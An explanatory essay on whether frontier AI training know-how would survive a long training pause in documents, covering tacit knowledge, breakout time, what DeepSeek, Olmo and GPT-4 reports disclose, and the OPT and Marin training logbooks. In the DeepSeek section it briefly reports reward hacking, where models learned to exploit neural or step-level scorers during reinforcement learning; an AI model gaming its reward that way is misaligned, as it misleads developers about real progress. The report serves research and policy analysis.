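# How much frontier AI training know-how would survive a pause in written form

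## What a training pause could erase, and what writing can preserve

A training pause is an agreed halt to AI training runs above a stated amount of computation, possibly lasting years or decades. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several. Most of the drafts are written with an eventual end in mind, because broad restrictions would also mean giving up the technology's benefits, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

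A pause would stop frontier training runs, which use thousands of AI chips or more to produce a model at or near the highest capability of its time. Few people have run one. Over a long pause, these people would take other jobs, forget details and retire, while papers, code, developers' reports and internal files would remain. How well the documents could replace these people's knowledge affects how quickly someone violating the pause could build a forbidden system and how well everyone else could resume training afterward.

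Suppose a pause begins in 2027, and in 2037 a government assembles sixty able engineers. They have a data centre with 20,000 chips and an archive of the published papers, the public code and part of one former laboratory's internal files. Several of them have trained small models below the legal limit, but none has ever carried out a frontier training run, and they have no access to anyone who has.

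### The stages of a frontier run

The team's work starts with data. A language model learns from trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Engineers gather them from web pages, books and program code, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind of text to keep. They must know which filters improve the model and which remove useful variety. A surviving filter script contains the threshold its author chose, but it may not record the thresholds the author tried and rejected, or the reasons for the choice.

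Frontier runs are too expensive to repeat just to compare settings, so teams train a series of small models first. They plot each model's prediction error against the computation used to train it, fit a curve, and use it to predict the error at full size. A common form of the curve is L = E + aC^(−b), where L is the prediction error, C is the computation, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and a and b are constants estimated from the small runs. The hard part is knowing which settings carry over from small models to large ones, and how far beyond the last data point to trust the curve. A pause that permits small runs would preserve this skill better than most, though nobody could check the predictions at full size.

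In the initial training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and software adjusts its parameters after each batch of text. No single chip can hold a frontier model, so software called a distributed training framework splits the parameters and data across many chips, which exchange results at every step. The team must know how to divide the work so that chips do not sit idle waiting for one another. The best division depends on the chips and the network between them, so one that works very well in 2026 may work poorly on the hardware of 2037.

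If each of the 20,000 chips failed once in five years on average, the cluster would lose one about every two hours. The team therefore saves copies of the model's state at intervals, replaces the failed chip and restarts from the last copy. Software can do most of this. Faults that don't stop the run are harder to handle. A chip may return slightly wrong numbers, or the prediction error may suddenly jump with no obvious cause. Somebody then has to decide whether to wait, go back and skip the latest data, change a setting, or halt everything and look for a bug. A wrong guess can waste days of the whole cluster's time.

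After initial training, a model can reliably do little besides continue text. Post-training makes it useful through later stages such as fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a scoring program or a judge rewards the better attempts. The team must know what to reward, in what order and for how long, and how to notice when scores rise but the model's work doesn't improve.

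Evaluation measures the result, but it also runs throughout the project because a poor result may come from any earlier stage. A low score can mean a weak model or a badly built test, and a high one can mean that the test questions leaked into the training data. People who have watched several healthy runs can compare a new run with those. The 2037 team would have to learn from documents what a healthy run looks like.

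### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge that someone has recorded in text, code, data or diagrams, so that others can copy it without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgment that people or teams hold but have not written down, and perhaps cannot.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell" and gives the example of a cyclist who keeps her balance but cannot explain how. According to Polanyi, a skilled person relies on many particulars while attending to the whole they make up. He held that attending to a single particular destroys its meaning, so she cannot list what she relied on. An engineer who looks at an error curve and feels that something is wrong with the run may be similarly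 unable to list what led her to think so.

Later writers applied the idea to technology. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in parentheses matter a great deal for an archive. Before the pause begins, a diligent interviewer can record knowledge that experts merely have not written down, but not knowledge that they cannot put into words.

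The sociologist Harry Collins spent nearly forty years distinguishing these cases, beginning in the 1970s with a study of how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to reviewers of his book on the subject, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but it isn't, because people are keeping secrets or because an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. In Carrigan's account of Iran's centrifuge programme, the engineers had the materials and plenty of information, yet many of their centrifuges became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. The technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a machine turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The programme lost a number of centrifuges and probably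 weeks of work finding this out, though the instruction to wear fabric gloves fits on one line. Frontier training runs surely depend on similar unwritten details, such as a default setting that everyone in one laboratory knew to change.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. AI training should need little of it, since most of the work is done on computers.

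Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people pick it up by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Training also requires judgments of this kind, such as whether a dataset is clean enough, an answer is good enough, or a bump in a curve is cause for alarm.

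Collins thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can spell out collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He also warns that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, who must in every case find someone who knows. He now thinks much of what the laser builders learned only through personal contact was relational. So a craft may have spread only from person to person even though people could have written it down. They can easily miss the chance to do so, because experts are poor judges of what a stranger doesn't know.

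Tacit knowledge can also become codified over time. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes the early years of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, when each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Later, laboratories could buy a standard machine and train their staff to use it. If training software comes to include its users' tricks in the same way, a later pause will leave more know-how in code than an earlier one.

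### The written floor

The written floor is the highest capability that a competent team without frontier experience could reach from surviving text and code alone, within a stated time and with a stated amount of computing power. In symbols, it is F(R, s, T, C), where R is the surviving records, s is the team's skill, T is the time and C is the computing power.

Changing any of the four can change the answer. Five graduate students with sixty-four chips and one year might get a small working model out of the 2037 archive. The sixty engineers with 20,000 chips and three years have enough time and computing power to ruin a run, find the fault and start over. Computing power makes up for missing text, because a team can test what nobody wrote down. Given unlimited time and chips, a good team would regain the old frontier even if every document were lost, since the people who first reached it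 had no manual either. Unlike them, the team would know from the start that it was possible, an advantage Dennis notes in the case of the atomic bomb. The claim that the papers are enough is therefore incomplete without the team, the deadline and the number of chips.

Comparing the same team with and without the archive, F(R, s, T, C) − F(∅, s, T, C), isolates what the records contribute. This contribution can also be measured as a reduction in rebuild effort, the number of team-months needed to regain a lost capability. An archive that cuts rebuild effort from forty team-months to ten saves thirty.

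Former staff, the smaller runs that an agreement permits, and existing AI models may also preserve know-how through a pause. For instance, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can recover tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour and help pass it on to novices. The written floor measures what text and code preserve by themselves, so it excludes these other sources, except to the extent that practice on small runs makes readers more competent.

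Anyone who argues that the floor is high, and that a pause would therefore erase little, needs four premises:

1. The records are complete enough. Somebody wrote down what each stage requires.
2. The records survive the pause.
3. They stay usable. The code still runs, or a reader can make it run on the chips of the day.
4. A competent reader can act on them without help from the people who wrote them.

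Public debate tends to conflate these premises. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an Australian Institute of International Affairs commentary against pauses, states that "knowledge, once spread, cannot be uninvented". Spreading knowledge protects copies of it, which supports the premise about survival but offers much less support for the other three. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that a loss of tacit knowledge could in time uninvent even nuclear weapons.

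If each of the four premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. This calculation is too harsh in one respect, because a premise can be partly true. A gap in the records may only mean that developers restart from a lower level or take longer to recover. Dennis similarly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but leads to more early failures, higher costs and delays.

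His history of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, is relevant to the premise about the reader. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the machine, but physicists elsewhere often could not build one without the help of somebody from Berkeley. Merle Tuve, among the best experimenters of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure of success. His choice suggests that even an excellent reader thought the papers a poor substitute for a person, though he might have succeeded with the papers alone. The 2037 team has no such graduate to hire.

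### Breakout and resumption

Breakout time is the time between deciding to break a pause and building a prohibited system. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, and a proposal of September 2026 applies the same approach to AI. Governments would limit models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities, such as AI that improves itself without human help. The stronger the models they allowed, the fewer chips they could allow. The target is long because the estimates are so uncertain. If experts estimate three years, the real figure might be one, which still leaves institutions time to react, while an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months.

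The proposal takes the skilled team for granted. By year ten of a pause a government may not have one, and then the written floor enters the calculation. As a rough rule,

B ≈ max(H, K) + R,

where B is the breakout time, H the time to gather chips and build a data centre, K the time to relearn the craft, and R the length of the run. The larger of H and K counts because engineers can study while the builders work. Finke cites a figure of twelve months for the fastest planned data centre of gigawatt scale. With H at twelve months, an archive that cuts K from ten months to two changes nothing, whereas one that cuts K from thirty-six months to twelve takes two years off the breakout time. The rule flatters the team a little, since nobody can practise fault handling on chips that have not arrived.

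Growth in computing power during a pause shortens breakout time, which is how long a country that secretly resumes training needs to catch the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries during which computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch the halted leader if it resumes at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumes after two years. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates for any real country. The model leaves out forgetting, because capability in it cannot fall. If little know-how survives in writing, breakout times should shrink more slowly over a long pause than they do in Gan's model.

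People who want a pause to hold therefore have a reason to prefer that little know-how survives in writing. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, relies on the relevant research skills being rare, likely held by only thousands or tens of thousands of people. Good instructions would weaken that barrier. But most proposals also include an eventual restart, when written know-how would be useful. A team that can read about its predecessors' faults, tests and safety measures is less likely to repeat their mistakes on very powerful machines.

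Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would require frontier companies to open-source their algorithms as training resumed after an initial halt, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. This would deliberately raise the minimum level of training know-how available to everyone.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in a personal capacity. He expects that if rivals share methods in order to approve one another's next steps, those methods would leak to illicit projects and shorten the feasible pause. Algorithms are also harder to police than chips. He calculates that if better methods keep halving the computation needed for a given result every eight months, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years,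 though he expects progress to slow during a pause.

The harm from a high floor therefore depends on how many chips escape control. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a covert project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

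## What model technical reports say and leave out

A high written floor depends first on somebody having written down what each stage of training requires. The obvious place to check is the technical report, in which a developer describes how it built a model and how well the model performed. These reports vary widely in how much they disclose. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published the exact schedule of adjustments it made during training for one of its largest models, but OpenAI declined to disclose even the size of GPT-4.

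### A checklist for a rebuilding team

The engineers of 2037 would need eight things from the reports in their archive:

1. **Architecture**: the number, type and size of the model's layers, and how they connect.
2. **Data**: where the text came from, what the filters removed, and the share of each kind of text in the mixture.
3. **Token budget and schedule**: how many tokens the model read, in what order and in what lengths.
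4. **Optimizer settings, and how the developer chose them**: the optimizer is the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch. Its most important setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.
5. **Chip layout**: the number and type of chips, the network between them, and the way the software divided the work.
6. **Post-training**: the example answers, the reward signals and the reinforcement learning environments, which are the simulated tasks on which the model practises.
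7. **Failed experiments**: what the developer tried and gave up, and why.
8. **Total cost**: chips, time and money, including all the trial runs.

Engineers can copy an architecture and a list of settings into a program. If the program doesn't work as expected, or their chips differ from the original ones, they also need to know why those choices were made and what failed. They need the total cost earlier, when planning, because a team that budgets only for the successful run will probably never reach it.

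### What DeepSeek discloses

DeepSeek releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and documents them unusually well. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The report gives the number of layers (61), the number of experts in each layer that has them (256 that the router chooses from and one that every token uses), and even the spread of the parameters' random starting values.

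The optimizer settings are just as exact. The learning rate rises to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and stays there until the model has trained on 10 trillion tokens. It then falls to a tenth of that value over the next 4.3 trillion, and the last 500 billion tokens use two fixed rates. An engineer could copy these settings in an afternoon, but DeepSeek doesn't explain why it chose 10 trillion tokens over 8 or 12, so a reader with a larger model or different data can't tell which numbers to change.

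The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives much less detail about the data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with more languages and a larger share of mathematics and programming than for its previous model, but the report gives neither the old shares nor the new ones. It does record that DeepSeek rearranged one document in ten so that the model would learn to fill in a missing middle. The archive would therefore preserve the exact details of a minor technique but very little about the composition of the training text.

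DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, eight to a machine. Its engineers wrote their own training framework and fitted the communication code to their cluster's network. Links inside a machine were about 3.2 times as fast as links between machines, so the engineers sent each token to at most four machines. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. This would still be a good worked example in 2037, but it shouldn't be copied onto a different network.

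V3 became famous for its low cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Of the total, $5.328 million is for initial training, $238,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and only $10,000 for post-training. The total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to measure its effect.) It also excludes salaries, since it covers only chip time.

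DeepSeek's comparisons give an idea of how much computation trials take. To test two new features, it trained models with and without each one, at two sizes. The larger models had about 229 billion parameters and trained on more than 500 billion tokens. Computation is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens, and by that measure these eight runs took about 11 percent as much computation as the official run. Both features worked. DeepSeek surely also ran experiments on ideas that didn't, and a rebuilding team would have to run its own.

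The next model, R1, began as V3's base model, the version that had finished initial training but not post-training. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length before answering. R1's peer-reviewed article of September 2025 gave a training cost of US$294,000 for work on 512 H800 chips, a figure that was not in the version published that January, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* points out that the figure excludes the much larger cost of the base model.

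V3 and R1 also each look cheaper because their development overlapped. DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to write the mathematics, coding and logic answers for V3's post-training. The $10,000 reported for that post-training presumably excludes the cost of developing the R1 model.

DeepSeek documented its reasons and failures better for R1 than for V3. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps the paths of research projects as graphs, uses R1 as a case because DeepSeek explained the purpose of each stage. For instance, DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score answers during large-scale reinforcement learning because the model could learn to exploit the scorer. The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes two abandoned ideas in a section headed "Unsuccessful Attempts". One was to reward each step of the model's reasoning, but DeepSeek found it hard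 to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step was right, and the model exploited the scorer. The other was a tree search like the one that Go-playing programs use. It depended on a second model to judge unfinished answers, and DeepSeek could not train that model well enough.

These explanations could save a later team months. But a team with a better way to judge unfinished answers would not learn from them whether the search is worth trying again.

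The peer-reviewed article *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also gives test scores for the intermediate versions. An experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 77.9 percent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The first development version of R1, which was initially trained on a small set of example answers, solved only 59.0 percent, and the finished R1 solved 79.8 percent. Without these scores, a team that got 59 percent at the same point might conclude that it had made a mistake and start again.

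*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger of which, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The paper again gives precise settings, but its data section lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents without their shares. The training schedule also omits some numbers. The smaller model used dense attention, in which each token can draw on all the earlier ones, for its first trillion training tokens, then switched to a method that needs less compute. DeepSeek says only that the dense attention stage was "longer" for V4-Pro.

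The most valuable pages for a rebuilding team describe a training problem. V3's training had been "remarkably stable", and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier copy of the model. During V4's training, the prediction error kept jumping, and going back to an earlier copy only postponed the next jump. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. They found two remedies, which were to have the router use a slightly older copy of the parameters for a while and to cap the extreme values. DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why either works, and it doesn't specify how old the router's copy should be or how long to use it. Readers still get a symptom, a likely cause and something to try, which is rare in a technical report and more common in the logbooks that some teams keep during a run.

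V4's post-training would be harder to rebuild. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Each specialist needed its own tasks and rewards. The method fits in one equation, but a team would have to create the tasks again.

### A fully open release

Fully open models come with their weights, data, code and logs. The best-known family is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and says the release includes "every stage, checkpoint, data point, and dependency" used to build them. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The release includes the training text, the programs that removed duplicates and mixed sources, the training and testing code, separate datasets for each stage of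 post-training, and the training logs.

With such a release, a team can check its own work stage by stage. For *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), researchers downloaded Olmo models saved after fine-tuning, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and in final form. The newest model they used, in the autumn of 2026, was from the Olmo 3.1 32B series. If a rebuilt model matches the published one after fine-tuning but falls behind it after the next stage, the engineers know to look for the fault in that next stage.

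Many other "open" recipes start partway through training. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build fully open search agents, does not count the search agent DR Tulu as fully open. DR Tulu's developers released their data and code, but they started from an open-weight model whose training data and recipe are not fully available. Such a recipe helps only a team that still has the starting model, and that model does not count toward the written floor.

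Olmo's limitation is its size. The model has 32 billion parameters, and V4-Pro has fifty times as many. Competent engineers could probably rebuild Olmo from its archive, and they would learn a great deal about data, but the archive can't document faults that appear only in much larger runs.

### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI broke with earlier practice in its March 2023 report on GPT-4 by withholding the model's size, hardware, training computation, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. The report does describe the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then with human feedback.

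Closed developers now usually publish system cards, which focus on tests of a model's abilities and risks. These results help a builder set a target, but the cards include very little about how to train a model that meets it.

| What a team needs | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, *DeepSeek-R1* and *DeepSeek-V4* | *Olmo 3* | GPT-4 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Detailed | Detailed, with working code | Transformer of undisclosed size |
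| Data | Token totals and broad categories, without shares | The datasets, with the code that cleaned and mixed them | Public and licensed text, without details |
| Token budget and schedule | Nearly complete, with some lengths missing | In the data, code and logs | Withheld |
| Optimizer settings and reasons | Exact settings, few reasons | Exact settings in code and logs | Withheld |
| Chip layout | Detailed for V3, but fitted to one cluster | Public training code | Withheld |
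| Post-training | Methods and types of reward, with most data only summarised | Datasets and code for each stage | Human feedback, without details |
| Failed experiments | Two for R1, with reasons | Logs cover the released models | None |
| Total cost | V3: $5.576 million without trials. R1: $294,000 without its base model | Logs cover the released models, not all the trials | Withheld |

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

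*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four of these concern the resources that go into a model, including twelve on how the company acquired its data and nine on computing. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices, but gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek.

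The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people used the models after release.

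Part of the fall in scores comes from changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and scored some companies for the first time. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training computation and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025, although it remained among the top three.

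The index also imperfectly measures what a rebuilding team could learn. It gives points for usage policies and information on economic effects, which don't help anyone train a model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average only 30, yet the V3 report contains more of what an engineer would need to know than that score suggests. But the topics on which companies disclose least include two of the most important items on the checklist. If the decline continues, a pause in 2027 would leave some of the poorest records for the last and strongest models.

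### Why the same things go missing

Competition explains much of what labs disclose and omit. An architecture is hard to hide once the weights are public, so DeepSeek gives away little by describing it. A carefully filtered dataset can remain an advantage for years if it is kept private.

The data also carries legal risk. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and publishing a complete list of sources would make the next lawsuit against a developer easier to prepare. Closed developers have a safety reason to withhold details too, sincere in some cases, because a good training recipe helps people who would misuse the model.

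Developers also split details across documents to save space, which makes the details easier to lose. DeepSeek's V4 report refers readers to the V3 report for architectural details it doesn't specify, and the V3 report refers them to the V2 report for minor details. Guo and colleagues describe the data and the total cost in a separate supplement. An archivist who saved only the latest report, or only the main article, would lose settings that the developer had published.

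Finally, researchers seldom publish failures. A failed experiment earns little credit and is awkward to write up, because the idea may have been sound and the code faulty. The R1 paper's description of two abandoned methods is memorable largely because few other developers have published anything similar.

None of these pressures makes secrecy inevitable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, not on industry-wide incentives, and IBM's score of 95 supports this. But five large developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. These developers matter most for an archive because they have carried out many of the largest training runs.

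### Can cheap trials fill the gaps?

A competent team can rediscover many of the missing settings by experiment. DeepSeek trained models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to compare ways of spreading work evenly among V3's experts. At both sizes, the better methods lowered the prediction error by the same small amount, 0.005. A team could repeat these tests on a few machines and compare data filters and mixtures in much the same way.

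Readers can also learn what one report leaves out by comparing several. DeepSeek's peak learning rate fell as its models grew, from 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the smaller V4 model, with 284 billion parameters, to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for V3 and 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for V4-Pro. The models differ in other ways, but a reader can use this trend to make a sensible first guess for a new size.

However, small runs can mislead. One of V3's new features was predicting two tokens ahead instead of one. In the smaller test model, this raised the score on a broad knowledge test from 50.0 to 53.3, but in the larger one the score fell from 67.5 to 66.6. Programming scores improved at both sizes. The drop may be noise, but a team with only the small result would have expected a gain on the knowledge test that the larger model didn't show.

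Other gaps can't be filled with small runs. Engineers can't find out how long V4-Pro's dense stage should last without training a similar model on more than a trillion tokens. V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained smoothly, so even a large, successful run didn't reveal the jumps in prediction error that later occurred in V4. Engineers also can't use a cluster of 64 chips to tune how work is divided across 20,000.

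Reinforcement learning has a threshold of its own, which follows from the arithmetic of DeepSeek's method. The model attempts each problem several times, and the software gives attempt i the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the spread of the rewards in the group. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, the numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Before its reinforcement learning began, the model that Guo and colleagues trained already solved 15.6 percent of the competition problems. Suppose a model has that chance on every attempt and makes sixteen attempts. At least one will succeed about 93 percent of the time. For a small model with a chance of one in a thousand, the figure is 1.6 percent. Engineers can practise on easier problems, but they can't test a set of hard tasks until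 they have a model strong enough to solve some of them.

How much trial and error a team has time for depends on how much computation its target model needs. In three years, the 20,000 chips of 2037 would supply about 526 million chip-hours. If they were no faster than H800s, V3's official run would take about half a percent of that, so the team could have dozens of failed attempts. V4-Pro needed roughly three times V3's computation, which would still leave time for many failures. But if the target model occupies the whole cluster for three months, the team gets twelve attempts at most, and using all twelve would leave no chip time for small experiments. A fault that first appeared in the tenth week would waste most of an attempt.

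## Public training logbooks and playbooks

If the 2037 team can make only twelve full-sized training runs, it will want to learn from other people's runs. A training logbook is a dated record, kept during a run, of faults, decisions and changes. It preserves the order of events, the wrong guesses and what the engineers knew when they made each decision, whereas a technical report mostly describes the run that worked. Few developers have published a logbook. ML Engineering's *Publicly available training LLM/VLM logbooks* (2024), a list for practitioners, has one entry from 2021 and three from 2022.

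### The OPT-175B logbook

In late 2021, Meta trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3. The company released the 114-page training logbook in 2022, hoping it would help newcomers to the field.

At a workshop, Meta's Susan Zhang described a training run by five engineers who had about 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips for three months, according to Teague's unofficial minutes, *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022). The engineers calculated that training would take 33 days without interruption, which seemed to leave two months for preparation. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. The eleventh attempt used their best guesses at the settings but also became unstable, so they replaced it with a twelfth, which they tended closely until it finished.

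*OPT*, the paper on the model (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), summarises the hardware trouble in one paragraph. On 992 chips, the team had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. They cycled out more than 100 machines, in a cluster that held only 124 at a time, with eight chips in each. They estimated that software restarted the run another 70 times or more. Someone outside the team could follow the manual restart procedure without asking anyone. The engineers paused the run, tested the machines, isolated any that looked faulty and resumed from the last saved copy of the model.

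Other entries record accidents that no procedure would cover. In a discussion thread about the logbook with nharada and others, one reader quoted an entry in which the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while adding spare machines.

The prediction error was harder to manage. It sometimes diverged, meaning it climbed and didn't come back down. OPT's software stored the parameters in a 16-bit number format that rounds very small values to zero. To avoid losing small training signals, it multiplied them by a scale factor, which it reduced whenever a number grew too large for the format. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the error diverged, this factor tended to fall to zero and the outputs of the model's last layer rose sharply. They therefore restarted from a copy saved while the factor was still at least 1.0, using a lower learning rate.

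The team used judgment to decide how far to lower the learning rate. In Zhang's account of the run, they first cut the peak rate from 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ to match GPT-3. They then lowered it to 5.4 and 4.0, raised it back to 6.0, and lowered it again to 4.5 and 3.0. Only the first change comes with a reason for the number. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* praise the team for logging the intent behind each experiment. This helps a reader, but an intent such as "improve stability" doesn't explain why the team chose 4.0 at one point and 4.5 at another. Teague reports that the engineers had no formal process and settled most choices by debating them, so the arguments that would explain the numbers were mostly spoken.

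In the MLSys Seminar's announcement of another talk, Zhang said the experiments would look "rather haphazard", because the team lacked the computing time to test every choice.

Even so, readers can use the history to correct the paper. According to the paper, the team tried a simpler optimizer called SGD, saw progress stall and switched back. In Zhang's fuller account, the engineers first imitated SGD by changing the settings of their existing optimizer, then discovered that one setting had never taken effect, which invalidated the results. They then tried SGD itself, but a bug forced them to leave out one component, and the learning rate was probably too low. Someone who read only the paper might conclude that SGD doesn't work at this size, when in fact the team had never tested it properly.

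Stray escape characters had earlier got into the training text, and this mistake was just as misleading. The prediction error fell because the model was learning to predict those characters, which would have looked like progress on a chart.

### One fault from symptom to remedy

Marin, an open laboratory at Stanford, publishes its experiments and training logs along with its code and data (Kilaru and Hall, 2025, *Stanford's Marin foundation model*). In 2025 it trained a 32-billion-parameter model by scaling up a recipe that had worked at 8 billion. Marin's published retrospective on this run documents one fault from beginning to end.

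The prediction error jumped far more often than it had in the smaller model, though it soon came down each time. Some outsiders who saw the charts told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought it looked acceptable.

Looking for a warning sign, the engineers found that the gradient, the signal that tells the optimizer how to change the parameters, was usually about 0.2 in size, and that larger values often came before a jump. At step 56,400 they lowered the maximum gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2, but the jumps continued. They then noticed that unusually large changes to the parameters always came before the large gradients. From about step 72,200 they trimmed any change that exceeded the recent average by more than two standard deviations. They also began to skip the most extreme steps, on a tip from Luca Soldaini, one of Olmo's developers. These measures made the jumps less severe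 but did not stop them. The team also accidentally switched the trimming off for several thousand steps.

Around step 80,000 the error jumped and did not return to its old level. Marin's informal notes on the episode include the remark "I dunno why."

The engineers tried to fix the optimizer first. They rebuilt its internal records, which calmed the run for a few thousand steps before the jumps came back. They switched to another optimizer, Muon, which looked promising until the error began to climb. Because neither remedy lasted, they concluded that the fault lay in the attention layers, where the model decides how much each token should draw on the others. Attention scores a pair of tokens with the formula

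score = q·k / √d,

where q and k are lists of d numbers, one list for each token. If the numbers grow during training, a few scores can become so large that they drown out the rest. A technique called QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling q and k to a standard size before multiplying them.

The team added QK-Norm, kept the other parameters from step 80,000, and brought the learning rate back up over 1,000 steps. The error rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps, and the jumps then stopped.

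A later team could use this sequence of tests almost unchanged. The diagnosis is less certain than the fix, because the engineers changed the model and restarted the learning rate schedule at the same time. They also note that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so better settings might have been enough without it.

Olmo's developers and Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm protects large models from such jumps. The Marin team knew this but left QK-Norm out because its 8-billion-parameter model and a trial at 70 billion had both trained smoothly. The team later blamed "hubris". This bears on whether a competent reader can act on the records alone, because the team had the right advice in writing and could also talk to the people who wrote it, but didn't believe it applied. In 2037 the archive will contain hundreds of such precautions, and the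 engineers will have to decide which ones they need.

The smooth trial at 70 billion parameters also suggests that instability does not simply grow with size. OPT's engineers trained a 66-billion-parameter model alongside the main 175-billion-parameter one, and Teague reports that the smaller model was even less stable.

### Faults in the data

Two later problems in the same Marin run had nothing to do with the model's design. Near step 190,000 the error on the training text shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the error on text held back for testing did not change. An unstable model would have done worse on both, so the engineers suspected the order of the data. Their software chose the next piece of text with the formula

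p(x) = (ax + b) mod N,

where x counts the pieces read so far, N is the total number of pieces, and a and b are fixed whole numbers. With a suitable a, the formula picks every piece exactly once. But if a is small, the software reads neighbouring pieces one after another, and neighbours often come from the same source. The engineers switched to a method that mixes the pieces more thoroughly and went back to step 160,000.

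The other problem was that a set of mathematics data contained questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in a different format from the one the team used for scoring. Instead of raising the model's score, the leak lowered it to about 22 points below that of the weakest comparison model. The team had already corrected the filter meant to remove the questions, but the cluster still held an old copy of the data, so someone with only the filter script would see no sign of the error. After the second attempt, which also used different mathematics data, the GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1.

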